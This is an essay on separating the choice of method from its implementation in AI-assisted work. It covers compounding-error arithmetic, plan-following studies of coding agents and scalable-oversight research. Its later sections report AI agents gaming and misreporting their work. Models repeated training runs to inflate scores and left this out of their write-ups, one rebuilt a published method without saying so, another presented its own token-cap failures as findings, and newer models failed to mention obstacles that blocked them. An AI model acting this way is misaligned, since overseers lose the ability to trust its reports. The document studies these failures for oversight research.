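# Separating the choice of method from its implementation in AI-assisted work

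## What is being separated, and why people expect it to help

In AI-assisted work, method choice means deciding which approach to use to reach a goal, and implementation means carrying out that approach, such as by writing code, running commands or drafting text. Separating the two means settling the approach first, usually with a person making or approving the decision, and letting the AI start implementation only afterwards.

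The question became practical with AI agents, which are language models that use tools to take a sequence of actions. An agent can go from a one-line request to a finished analysis without stopping, making choices that the user never hears about. Some coding tools therefore have a plan mode, in which the agent may investigate and propose a written list of steps but may not change anything until the user approves. Advocates of the split expect fewer early mistakes that spoil later work, and they expect users to keep thinking about the problem. These expectations are plausible but could be wrong.

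### Three levels of decision

Suppose an analyst gives an AI agent a file of earnings records and asks whether a job-training programme raised wages. The analyst or the agent now has to make decisions at three levels.

The top level is the goal, which specifies the effect to be estimated and for whom. "Wages" might mean hourly pay or yearly earnings, and a programme that gets unemployed people into jobs can raise yearly earnings without changing hourly pay. The effect on the people who took part may also differ from the effect the programme would have on everyone. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, call this target quantity the estimand and want researchers to state it independently of any statistical model. The next level is the method, which covers whom to compare the trainees with, which records to exclude, and what statistical model to fit. The bottom level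 is the implementation, the code that loads the file and computes the number.

National Supported Work, an American programme of the 1970s, shows how much the middle level matters. It gave up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects. The evaluators randomly assigned about half of the people they studied to a control group, which gave them a trustworthy estimate of the effect. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced that control group with people drawn from national surveys and found that the usual statistical methods mostly failed to reproduce the experimental estimate. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) repeated the exercise with modern methods on a much-used subset of the male participants. Measured against the randomised control group, the programme raised yearly earnings by $1,794. A plain comparison of averages with the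 men in each of two surveys instead gives losses of $8,497 and $15,204.

All three figures use the same trainees and the same outcome, and differ only in the comparison group. The surveyed men were older and better schooled, and in 1975, before the training, they had earned nearly $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other, while the trainees had earned about $1,500. Any competent analyst would adjust for such differences, but the estimate then depends on the method of adjustment. With the second survey, nine methods, all using the same background characteristics, gave estimates from $4 to $2,420.

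Subtracting one average from another takes a line of code, and that line would contain no coding error and still give an estimate that is off by more than ten thousand dollars. *Labour by Design* (2022), a review of work by the economists David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, concludes that the choice of comparison group can matter at least as much as the econometric technique, and that the data alone may not show which choice is right.

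### The contested middle

Almost everyone would agree that the goal is a "what" and the code is a "how", but sources classify the choice of method differently. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of how people use its coding agent Claude Code, counts "which approach to take" as planning, and so as "what". *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, a summary of a study of management consultants from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, places techniques and formulas under "how". GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), which introduces a toolkit for working with coding agents, also treats technical choices as "how". Its specification covers what the software is for, who will use it and what success looks like, while a separate, later technical plan covers the choice of technologies and the architecture.

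How a study defines the "what" affects how to interpret its findings. Two studies could both find that people keep control of the "what", even if people chose the comparison group in one and the AI chose it in the other.

Software engineers debated this separation decades before language models. Siddiqi (1994), in *Challenging Universal Truths of Requirements Engineering*, quotes Alan Davis's remark that "one person's 'how' is another person's 'what'". In a stack of decisions, any middle level is the "how" of the level above it and the "what" of the level below. Siddiqi also relays a more damaging objection from William Swartout and Robert Balzer. They held that specification and implementation are intertwined, because a specification is just the part of the development already fixed and the implementation is the part still to be done. On that view, the two differ in timing rather than in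 the kind of decision involved.

The training data give Swartout and Balzer some support. Imbens and Xu, like most careful analysts, dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group. In the sample built around the second survey, this cut the experimental benchmark from $1,794 to $306, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exclusion rule looks like a detail of method, or even of data cleaning, but it changed the answer to "for whom?" because the benchmark now described a different set of men. An analyst could not have known which men would drop out before looking at the data. In work like this, it is probably impossible to settle the goal completely before anyone starts on the method. The objection does not rule out a looser split, in which a person decides the method after some exploration and before the main work.

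### Who decides on each side

With two kinds of decision and two parties there are four possible allocations. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, use them to sort consultants who worked with GPT-4, asking who selects what needs doing and who identifies how to do it. Applied to the wage question, with method counted as "how", their scheme looks like this:

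| Who decides what | Who decides how | The wage question | Name in the consultants study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | The analyst defines the effect and picks the comparison group, using the AI for background facts or polish | Centaur |
| Person | AI | The analyst defines the effect; the AI works out how to estimate it | Cyborg |
| AI | AI | The analyst uploads the file and takes the answer | Self-automator |
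| AI | Person | The AI picks the effect to look for; the analyst does the estimating | No consultant worked this way |

Candelon and colleagues explain the empty row by saying that professionals who give up control over what to work on tend to give up control over how as well. That may be so, but the row is empty partly because of where the researchers drew the line between "what" and "how". One of their consultants asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate, received a formula, and did the calculation in Excel. They count this consultant as deciding both. If the choice of formula counted as "what", the AI would have supplied the "what" and the consultant the "how", and this case would belong in the empty row.

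The split takes a few forms. The analyst can choose the method and have the AI implement it, for example by telling it to use the randomised control group, report the effect on participants and fit a particular regression. The AI can propose a plan for the analyst to approve, as in plan mode. Or the AI can advise on method while the person implements it, as the consultant with the spreadsheet did. Mixtures are common. In GitHub's toolkit, the developer names the preferred technologies and constraints, the agent writes a technical plan around them, and the developer can ask for several versions to compare.

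Plan approval has no fixed place in the table, because who chose the method depends on how the analyst reviews the plan. An analyst who reads "compare trainees with men in the national survey", objects, and asks for the randomised controls has chosen the method, while one who approves the plan after a glance has let the AI choose it. If the plan is good, both analysts may approve it unchanged, and the records of the two sessions will look much the same.

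### Catching a wrong method early

Compounding error is the fall in the chance of a correct result as steps that can each go wrong build on one another. Suppose the agent settles on the survey comparison in its second minute, then breaks the result down by age and schooling, draws charts, and drafts a memo recommending that the government close the programme. If the comparison was the wrong method, all the later work has to be discarded, even if every later step was carried out correctly. The software developer Boris Tane, drawing on about nine months of use in *How I Use Claude Code* (2026), writes that without a planning phase the agent makes a reasonable but wrong assumption, builds on it for 15 minutes, and leaves a chain of changes to undo. GitHub likewise warns that developers often discover an agent's wrong assumptions only deep into the implementation.

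The first argument for the split is therefore that a wrong method takes less work to catch and fix before anyone has built on it. This is almost self-evident for fixing, since striking out a line of a plan takes less work than redoing an analysis. But catching the error may not be easier at that stage, because some bad methods are easier to see in the result than in the plan. "Compare the trainees with men in the national survey" sounds sensible as a step in a plan, but the resulting estimate, that a training programme lowers each participant's earnings by $8,497 a year, plainly looks wrong. To object at the planning stage, the analyst has to know, or find out, how much more the surveyed men were already earning.

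Imbens and Xu ran a check that would have exposed the problem. They estimated the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training took place. The right answer is zero, but the survey comparisons all gave large negative numbers. Somebody has to think of running that check, though, and running it takes code. The first claim is therefore most believable when the person choosing the method has already looked into the problem. Tane has the agent write up its research on the existing software, and corrects the write-up, before asking for any plan.

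### Staying engaged

Deference is accepting an AI's proposal without judging it, and researchers call it overreliance when the proposal is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, regardless of how people feel about the system, and includes handing over a decision that one should have kept. The second part of this definition fits method choice well, because an analyst who never noticed that there was a comparison group to choose has deferred without seeing a proposal.

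The second claim for the split is that a person who decides the method stays engaged with the problem. In setting up an experiment on plan editing, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) argues that fixing a plan resembles debugging, which puts people in a critical frame of mind and so should help them judge the plan better. This claim can fail even if the first one holds, because a second AI could review plans and catch bad methods early without making the user any more engaged.

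Testing the claim requires a measure of deference. Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough, because someone who accepts everything will appear to have excellent judgment if the AI is usually right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that separate over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), and finds no agreed metric. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments.

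The most direct measure is how often people accept wrong proposals. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and secretly randomised whether the AI's answers were accurate. Participants accepted correct answers 93% of the time and incorrect ones 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. The 13-point gap between these rates is a better guide to how much participants judged the answers than the alarming 80% figure.

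Calibrated trust, meaning trust in an AI's output when it is right and distrust when it is wrong, gives credit for both kinds of correct judgement. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted a plan to produce a correct outcome, and had experts rate the plan from 1 to 5. For each plan the score is

$$CT_p = \mathbb{I}(\text{trust}=\text{yes},\ \text{quality}=5) + \mathbb{I}(\text{trust}=\text{no},\ \text{quality}<5)$$

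where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the conditions in the brackets hold and 0 if they do not. The score is strict, since a plan with one missing detail rates a 4 and the participant ought to distrust it. It also needs a baseline. Three of the six tasks came with correct plans, so a participant who trusted every original plan would score 50% without reading one.

Edits are easy to count but hard to interpret. Candelon and colleagues point out that someone who argues with the AI at length and then accepts a much-revised version can look the same in the data as someone who accepted the first draft.

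All of these measures are less reliable when the proposal is a method. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output is often partly correct, or a matter of opinion. The estimates from $4 to $2,420 came from respectable techniques, and without the experiment nobody could have known which ones an analyst should have rejected. Researchers who want a clear score need tasks with known answers, but the choice of method tends to be least disputed in those tasks.

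### The practitioners' advice and the rival expectation

Most people who use coding agents have not waited for measurements before separating planning from implementation. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code advises users to "separate research and planning from implementation to avoid solving the wrong problem", and recommends exploring, planning, implementing and committing, in that order. It says users should skip the plan if they could describe the change in one sentence. Tane's rule of February 2026 is stricter: "never let Claude write code until you've reviewed and approved a written plan". Tane writes corrections into the plan file ("we don't need caching here"), sends the agent back to revise it, and repeats this up to six times. The person therefore makes many of the method choices, even though the AI wrote the first draft. Tane credits the routine with less wasted effort and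 with control over architecture, which are roughly the two claims above. Tane's account is one developer's experience with no comparison case, and Anthropic sells the tool it is advising on.

The same documentation also gives a reason to expect the opposite. By default, Claude Code asks permission before actions that might modify the user's system, and Anthropic concedes that after the tenth approval "you're just clicking through". That remark is about prompts for single actions, whereas a plan arrives once and shows the whole approach. But a plan is also much longer, and GitHub admits, when inviting suggestions for its own plan-based toolkit, that "reading walls of text can be tedious". If approval becomes a formality, the split adds a step and the AI still chooses the method, though a person has now nominally approved it. In the wage example, the split makes a difference only if the analyst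 stops at the line about the national survey, partway through a tidy and reasonable-looking plan.

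## Compounding error: the arithmetic, and tests of AI agents working alone

The value of checking a method early depends on how often the AI picks a wrong one and on how much can still go wrong afterwards. A small model shows how the two interact. Suppose the AI picks a sound method with probability $m$ and then carries it out in $n$ steps, each of which it gets right with probability $p$. If the steps are independent of one another and a single mistake anywhere spoils the result, then

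$$P(\text{success}) = m \times p^n$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.8, $p$ is 0.99 and $n$ is 50. These figures are invented, but they roughly describe an agent that has to merge and clean the earnings records from the wage example, fit a model, draw the charts and draft the memo. The agent completes all 50 steps without an error about 60% of the time. Multiplying by 0.8 gives it about a 48% chance of a correct result, so it fails slightly more often than it succeeds, even though it usually picks a sound method and rarely gets a step wrong.

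Suppose a person reviews each method before the agent starts and corrects half of the wrong ones. That raises $m$ to 0.9 and success to about 0.54. If the same person instead set up automatic tests that halved the step error, $p$ would rise to 0.995 and success to about 0.62. With these numbers, improving the implementation increases success by more than twice as much as reviewing the method.

The ranking flips for shorter tasks and for more reliable agents:

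| Chance of success with $m$ = 0.8 | 10 steps, 1% step error | 50 steps, 1% step error | 50 steps, 0.01% step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Reviewer repairs half of the wrong methods | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Tests halve the step error | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

With a step error of 1%, reviewing the method helps more than improving the implementation for tasks of up to about 23 steps. In the right-hand column, where the agent makes one error in 10,000 steps, wrong methods cause about 98% of all failures, so better implementation could prevent very few of them. The case for separating method from implementation should therefore get stronger as agents get better at implementation, unless they get better at choosing methods just as quickly.

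The formula measures only whether the final result is right. A reviewer who catches a wrong method also keeps the agent from building more work on it. If engineers are right that late fixes take more effort than early ones, avoiding that wasted work could matter more than the extra six points of success.

### Reviewers who spoil good methods

So far the imaginary reviewer has only ever improved things. Real reviewers can also talk an AI out of a sound method, and people who edit AI plans in experiments sometimes do. Let $c$ be the share of wrong methods that the reviewer repairs and $h$ the share of sound methods that the reviewer spoils. After the review, the chance of a sound method is

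$$m' = m(1-h) + (1-m)c$$

The review helps only if $m'$ is larger than $m$, which rearranges to

$$h < \frac{c(1-m)}{m}$$

If the AI chooses sound methods for 80 out of 100 tasks and the reviewer repairs 10 of the 20 wrong ones, the review does net harm when the reviewer also spoils more than 10 of the 80 sound ones, or 12.5%. The limit is tight because there are four times as many sound methods to spoil as wrong ones to repair. It gets tighter as the AI improves. When 95% of the methods are sound ($m = 0.95$) and the repair rate is the same, the review does net harm if the reviewer spoils more than 2.6% of the sound methods. A reviewer who was a useful check on one model could therefore do net harm with its successor without having got any worse at the job.

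A person who approves everything has $c$ and $h$ both equal to zero, and so wastes some time but does no damage. Now suppose a reviewer can't tell a sound method from a wrong one, and sometimes replaces the AI's method with their own, equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. If the reviewer's method is sound with probability $g$, the condition reduces to $g > m$, which means the reviewer helps only if they are better than the AI at choosing methods.

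Reviewers who are worse than the AI at choosing methods can still help, but they have to be selective. They must object to wrong methods more often than to sound ones, by a factor greater than

$$\frac{m}{1-m} \times \frac{1-g}{g}$$

If $m$ is 0.8 and $g$ is 0.6, the factor is about 2.7. For comparison, the participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment rejected 20% of the AI's wrong answers and 7% of its correct ones, a factor of about 2.9. This is only a rough guide, because judging puzzle answers differs from judging plans. Reviewers with those rejection rates and a $g$ of 0.6 would raise $m$ from 0.8 to about 0.802. The chance of a correct final result would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point, even though the reviewers object to a fifth of the bad methods.

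### Implementation with the method supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same $p^n$, without the term for the method. They turn it around to ask how long a task can get before the chance of success falls below some threshold $s$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

For a 50% chance of success, a step accuracy of 99% allows about 69 steps, 99.5% allows 138, and 99.9% allows 693. A gain in accuracy that looks trivial on a test of single questions can therefore multiply the length of task that a model can finish. Including the probability $m$ that the method is right changes the numerator to $\ln(s/m)$. With $m$ at 0.8 and $p$ at 0.99, the horizon is about 47 steps. It grows to 58 if a reviewer repairs half of the wrong methods, or to 94 if tests halve the step error. If $m$ is below 0.5, there is no horizon, because even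 a perfect implementation cannot raise the success rate to 50%.

Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and say that it makes two simplifying assumptions, that step accuracy is constant and independent and that the model doesn't correct itself. They then built a task to test how models perform when they have nothing to plan. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn the researchers name a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the list of words provides the plan and the dictionary provides the knowledge, the task tests only execution.

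All but the smallest models in the first test got the first step right almost every time. But when the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answered without reasoning first, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant step accuracy of 99% would have kept that chance above 50% until turn 69, so its accuracy was either well below what the first step suggested or falling as the task went on.

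The model's accuracy was falling, and to find out why, the researchers rewrote its earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did. Larger models handled a long history almost perfectly when it had no errors, but they too did worse when it contained some. The simple formula is too optimistic for these models because one error makes the next more likely.

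Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. The accuracy of the Qwen3 "thinking" models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training these models on success at whole tasks may weaken their tendency to continue whatever pattern they see, or that the models work out each turn afresh. This is encouraging for agents, most of which now reason before acting, but in the task tested, a model could still add the next number correctly when the previous total was wrong. In real work, a later step often depends on the content of an earlier one. For example, an analyst's agent that has merged two files wrongly can reason correctly about the merged file and still get a wrong answer.

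In a final test the researchers gave each model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one slip in 10,000 steps, the rate in the right-hand column of the table above. These models are from 2025, and newer ones have since been released, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2. But looking up and adding small numbers is far easier than most steps in a real project, and Sinha and colleagues note that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on real ones.

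#### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves, without a single error. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the language model only had to apply it to the current position. The system chose each move by a vote among repeated samples of the model. In one version, the first candidate move to get three votes won.

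Voting of this kind greatly reduces errors when they are independent. Suppose a model gets 1% of moves wrong and, in the worst case, its wrong answers all agree with each other. Three wrong votes would arrive before three right ones only about once in 100,000 moves, so voting would cut the step error roughly a thousandfold. In the 50-step example, this would raise success from 0.48 to almost exactly 0.80, but no higher, because voting on the steps cannot correct a wrong choice of method.

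Errors were not fully independent even in this puzzle. A few of the million moves needed many more rounds of voting than the rest, as one would expect if the samples tended to go wrong together at those points. The system dealt with this partly by "red-flagging", which meant discarding answers that showed signs of trouble. Shared errors would probably affect a vote on the method much more. If most samples of a model would compare the trainees with men from a national survey, that comparison wins the vote, and the analyst sees what looks like a consensus for it. A move in Towers of Hanoi also has one right answer that depends only on the position of the disks, and few steps in a data analysis are like that.

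### What the formula gets wrong about good methods

The formula treats $m$, $p$ and $n$ as separate quantities, but the choice of method affects the other two. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their task, since in real work the plan can change both the number of actions and the difficulty of each. Suppose a reviewer finds no errors in the agent's methods but keeps asking for simpler ones, which cuts the average task from 50 steps to 30. With $m$ still at 0.8 and $p$ at 0.99, success rises to about 0.59. That is a larger gain than the reviewer in the first example achieved by correcting half of the wrong methods. Tane's note to the agent that "we don't need caching here" may well be a request of this kind.

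Self-correction also lowers an agent's effective step error, to $(1-p)(1-r)$ if it notices and fixes a share $r$ of its own slips. An agent that fixes half its slips therefore does as well as one that makes half as many. An agent can also correct its choice of method, by seeing that an approach is failing and trying another. If it would have abandoned a wrong method by itself, a reviewer who catches the mistake first only saves time. But an agent told to stick to an approved plan may be slower to abandon it.

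### Whether agents follow the plan

A reviewer's correction helps only if the agent acts on it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Plan to Action*, using 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The agent had to fix real bugs reported on GitHub, most of them from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They tested four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small), each under eight plan settings.

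In the four phases of the standard plan, the agent finds the relevant code, writes a test that reproduces the bug, patches the code, and validates the patch with tests. The plan is the same for every bug and does not tell the agent which fix to use, so it is more like a work routine than the choice of a comparison group. The agent gets the plan in its instructions at the start of the run, and nothing prevents it from departing from the plan later.

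To measure drift, Liu and colleagues combined three scores into one:

$$PC = (PPC \times POC \times PPF)^{1/3}$$

$PPC$ is the share of planned phases that appear in the run, $POC$ is the share that first appear in the planned order, and $PPF$ drops below 1 when the agent adds phases outside the plan. An agent that reads the code, patches it and submits has skipped two of the four planned phases. Its $PPC$ is 0.5, its $POC$ is 0.5 and its $PPF$ is 1, for an overall score of 0.63.

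All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini lost little, because they had evidently learned much the same routine in training and mostly followed it unprompted. The DeepSeek models lost more, and without the plan they tended to go straight from reading the code to patching it. Yet they were among the models that had followed the plan less faithfully when they had it. Liu and colleagues infer that a plan can steer an agent's reasoning even when the agent skips some of its phases.

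#### Bad plans and well-meant additions

Agents did worse overall with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fixed notably fewer bugs when the plan left out the reproduction phase, although both had done fairly well with no plan. With no plan, they often reproduced the bug by default, but a plan that omitted this phase made them less likely to do so. GPT-5 mini did much worse without the validation phase, because it used that phase to find out that a patch was wrong and try again, which is the self-correction in the formula.

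Adding steps to the plan could also hurt performance. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when Liu and colleagues added running the project's existing tests to the start and end of the plan, even though running them before changing any code is ordinary good practice. They think the long test output led the model to troubleshoot the test environment instead of looking for the bug. Asking for a summary at the end of the run made little difference to most models.

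DeepSeek-R1 is best left out of these comparisons because its results reflect an odd weakness in one model more than the effects of planning. Under several of the altered plans, it began to write its commands in the wrong format, and those runs ended in repeated errors. This happened in 349 cases when the plan lacked the reproduction phase and in 413 when the plan asked for a summary.

The changes in this experiment look like edits that a conscientious reviewer might make, although no person reviewed anything and the researchers applied each change to every bug. A reviewer who cuts a testing step to save time, or adds one out of caution, could lower the chance of success without touching the proposed fix. The spoiling rate $h$ should include this kind of damage, which the reviewer would have trouble seeing because the edited plan looks just as sensible as the original.

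The standard plan did not always help either. Each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs without a plan that it had failed to fix with one. Much of that was luck, since the same agent can fix a bug in one run and fail in the next. After Liu and colleagues allowed for this, between 4 and 16 bugs per model remained. They read those runs and found a recurring problem. The plan told the agent to write a test that reproduced the bug, but the agent wrote an incorrect test and then kept trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and produced a correct patch. The compounding error therefore started from a step the plan required, although Liu and colleagues also suspect that some of the correct patches came from memory, because the models may have seen these bugs in training.

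A change to a plan can also look useful by chance. When the researchers moved the patching phase ahead of reproduction, DeepSeek-V3 fixed 196 bugs instead of 191. The difference disappeared on the bugs where its results were stable from run to run. A developer who tries a new planning routine for a few weeks has far fewer cases and can't tell a gain of that size from chance.

#### Reminders

Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all the models, and the gain persisted on the stable subset. As a run gets longer, file contents and error messages pile up and the plan becomes a smaller and more distant part of what the model is reading, so repeating it is a simple remedy. This matters for separating the choice of method from its implementation because people normally approve the plan once, at the start, and the model drifts from it later.

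Successful runs did not always follow the plan more closely than failed ones. They did for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but the difference for DeepSeek-V3 was too small to mean much, and for GPT-5 mini it was slightly reversed. GPT-5 mini skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs and kept to the plan on hard ones, much as a sensible programmer would. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that is less likely to be in the models' training data, compliance fell by 13% on average, though the comparison used only 31 bugs.

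Review also helps less when the agent doesn't follow every correction. If the agent carries out only four in five of the reviewer's corrections, then correcting half of the wrong methods raises $m$ to 0.88, rather than the 0.9 expected with full compliance. The loss is small in this example, but it would be larger for agents that abandon commitments more often, as coding agents sometimes do even after a person has approved them. But drift may also protect the user from a bad correction. Devstral-small kept reproducing bugs before patching them even when the plan put patching first, and Liu and colleagues regard reproducing first as the better order for a model that relies on the test.

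### Which side is weaker in current models

Whether a person should focus on the method or the implementation depends on where models now fail. The most direct evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on a test that first withholds a method and then, in effect, supplies it.

Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new technique for training language models, with 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. It compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but it made training much slower and parts of it broke the rules of the task. Epoch put the figure at 15%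 after correcting for the slowdown and leaving out those parts. That remaining gain seems to have come from copying methods already available to Sol.

The models seem to have had trouble implementing a method as well as finding one. Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the work, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original paper's result. Epoch also gave the text of the paper to Fable 5, which had failed to invent anything, and it too fell short of the published result. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas "remains a bottleneck" alongside having them.

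Fable 5's attempt with the paper comes closest to separating method from implementation, because someone else had settled the method and the agent only had to implement it. In the formula, $m$ was close to 1, and the agent still failed. This was one very hard task, though. Inventing a technique that rivals a new research paper is much harder than choosing a sensible method from a textbook, so the test is weak evidence of how often an agent picks the wrong comparison group in an everyday analysis. Fable 5.1's attempt is hard to classify as a failure of either method or implementation, because it dropped a good method after its own implementation made the method look bad.

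Epoch's tests on its own office work are closer to ordinary use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, from planning research projects to designing graphics, and graded them by the standards that apply to employees. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones that called for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. This weakness lies in the contested middle between the general idea and the code, which a person would have to settle for separating method from implementation to help.

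A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. A model that uses its first idea without comparing it to others has hardly chosen a method, and a reviewer could help just by asking for alternatives. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that a second copy of the same AI may be a poor reviewer of plans.

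These results favour the split for open-ended work, where the AI's $m$ is probably low and a competent person has plenty of room to improve on it. The case is weaker for routine jobs. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A person who insisted on approving a plan for every such chart would catch few errors and risk spoiling many sound plans.

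### Faults that a plan does not show

Some faults in a method show up only when the agent carries it out. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and had to set a token budget, a cap on how much text each model could produce. It set the cap too low, and 22% of the runs ended without any answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In a plan, the token budget would have looked like a routine detail. Most researchers would be suspicious of the 22% at once if they looked at the results with the set-up in mind, but a person who approved the plan and came back for the conclusions might well have believed them.

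In the SDPO test, both Fable 5 and Sol went further. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and let chance make a useless technique look better. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. Nobody could have found this by reviewing a plan, because the agents did it only after the planned work had failed. People found it only by going through the submissions.

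*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) relays early testers' complaints about more everyday failures, in which the models got stuck in unproductive loops or ended tasks too soon. OpenAI believes that some of these reviewers missed last-minute improvements. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

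Suppose the analyst in the wage example had approved a plan to adjust for people's earnings before the programme, and the file with those earnings then turned out to be missing. If the agent worked around the gap without saying so, its estimate would no longer come from the approved method. The analyst would still believe that the estimate included the adjustment, and could cite the approved plan as evidence.

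## Breaking tasks into parts so that people can oversee AI

A person can correct an AI's choice of method only if they can tell a good method from a bad one, and this gets harder as the AI gets better at the work. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. An analyst who has never evaluated a training programme already faces this problem when supervising an agent that knows the econometrics textbooks.

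The simplest remedy is to let people question the AI. Bowman and colleagues found that participants who talked to an unreliable chat assistant did substantially better than the assistant did alone, and better than they did without it. Later results are less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested two simple oversight procedures and found no overall advantage for either. In their main experiment, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues caution against drawing broad conclusions about scalable oversight from this. It is still bad news for plan approval, because a diligent reviewer would also look into a proposal.

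A more ambitious remedy is to divide the work into parts small enough for a person to judge. Separating the choice of method from its implementation also divides work, so its advocates can use some of the evidence from this older research. However, a difference between the two kinds of division limits how much of that evidence applies.

### Factored cognition

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, presented the idea in a May 2018 talk under the name factored cognition. Ought asked whether people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small, mostly independent pieces. Each piece is a single question, given to one person who works on it in a separate workspace for perhaps 15 minutes. That person can answer the question, write notes, or ask sub-questions, which go to other people in their own workspaces. They see only what the asker passes along, and the asker combines their answers.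 A budget limits how many sub-questions each person can ask. A question about a long document, such as a novel, can include a pointer to it instead of the full text.

Working this way is inconvenient, but it leaves a written record of everything that went into the final answer, because no one carries unrecorded knowledge from one workspace to the next. A supervisor can then inspect a single step without understanding the rest, and a machine-learning system can learn to imitate the steps.

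Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues give a small example in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), with a language model doing all the work:

- Could Scooby Doo fit in a kangaroo's pouch? *No.*
  - What type of animal is Scooby Doo? *A Great Dane.*
  - How big is an average Great Dane? *32 to 36 inches tall at the shoulder.*
  - How big is an average kangaroo pouch? *About 12 inches deep and 8 inches wide.*

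The model first splits the top question into sub-questions. It then answers each one in a fresh context, so the context for the question about Great Danes doesn't mention a kangaroo. Some sub-questions depend on the answers to others. For example, the question about Great Danes has to come after the one about what Scooby Doo is. Finally, the model gets the original question again with the three answers and concludes that Scooby Doo would not fit.

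A person could check each of these answers in a minute. But nobody asked how far a pouch can stretch, and none of the three answerers could have noticed that this question was missing. The omission makes no difference for a Great Dane, though it might for a smaller dog.

### From trees of people to trained models

Ought wanted to use such trees to train AI through iterated amplification, a scheme that the researcher Paul Christiano had proposed. The amplification step gives a person several assistants, so that the group can answer harder questions than the person could alone. Adding levels of assistants makes the group more capable but much slower. If each worker consults two others, ten levels need about a thousand workspaces and twenty levels need about a million. The scheme therefore adds only one level at a time, then trains a model to give the group's answers directly. Copies of that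 fast model serve as the assistants in the next group, and the cycle repeats. Ideally, the model ends up answering as the original person would with an enormous amount of help.

Ought hoped that such a system could cause a bad outcome only through a series of steps that people had endorsed, but called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour. It also said that the training step would need better techniques than existed in 2018, and that even with them it would probably not work for some subjects.

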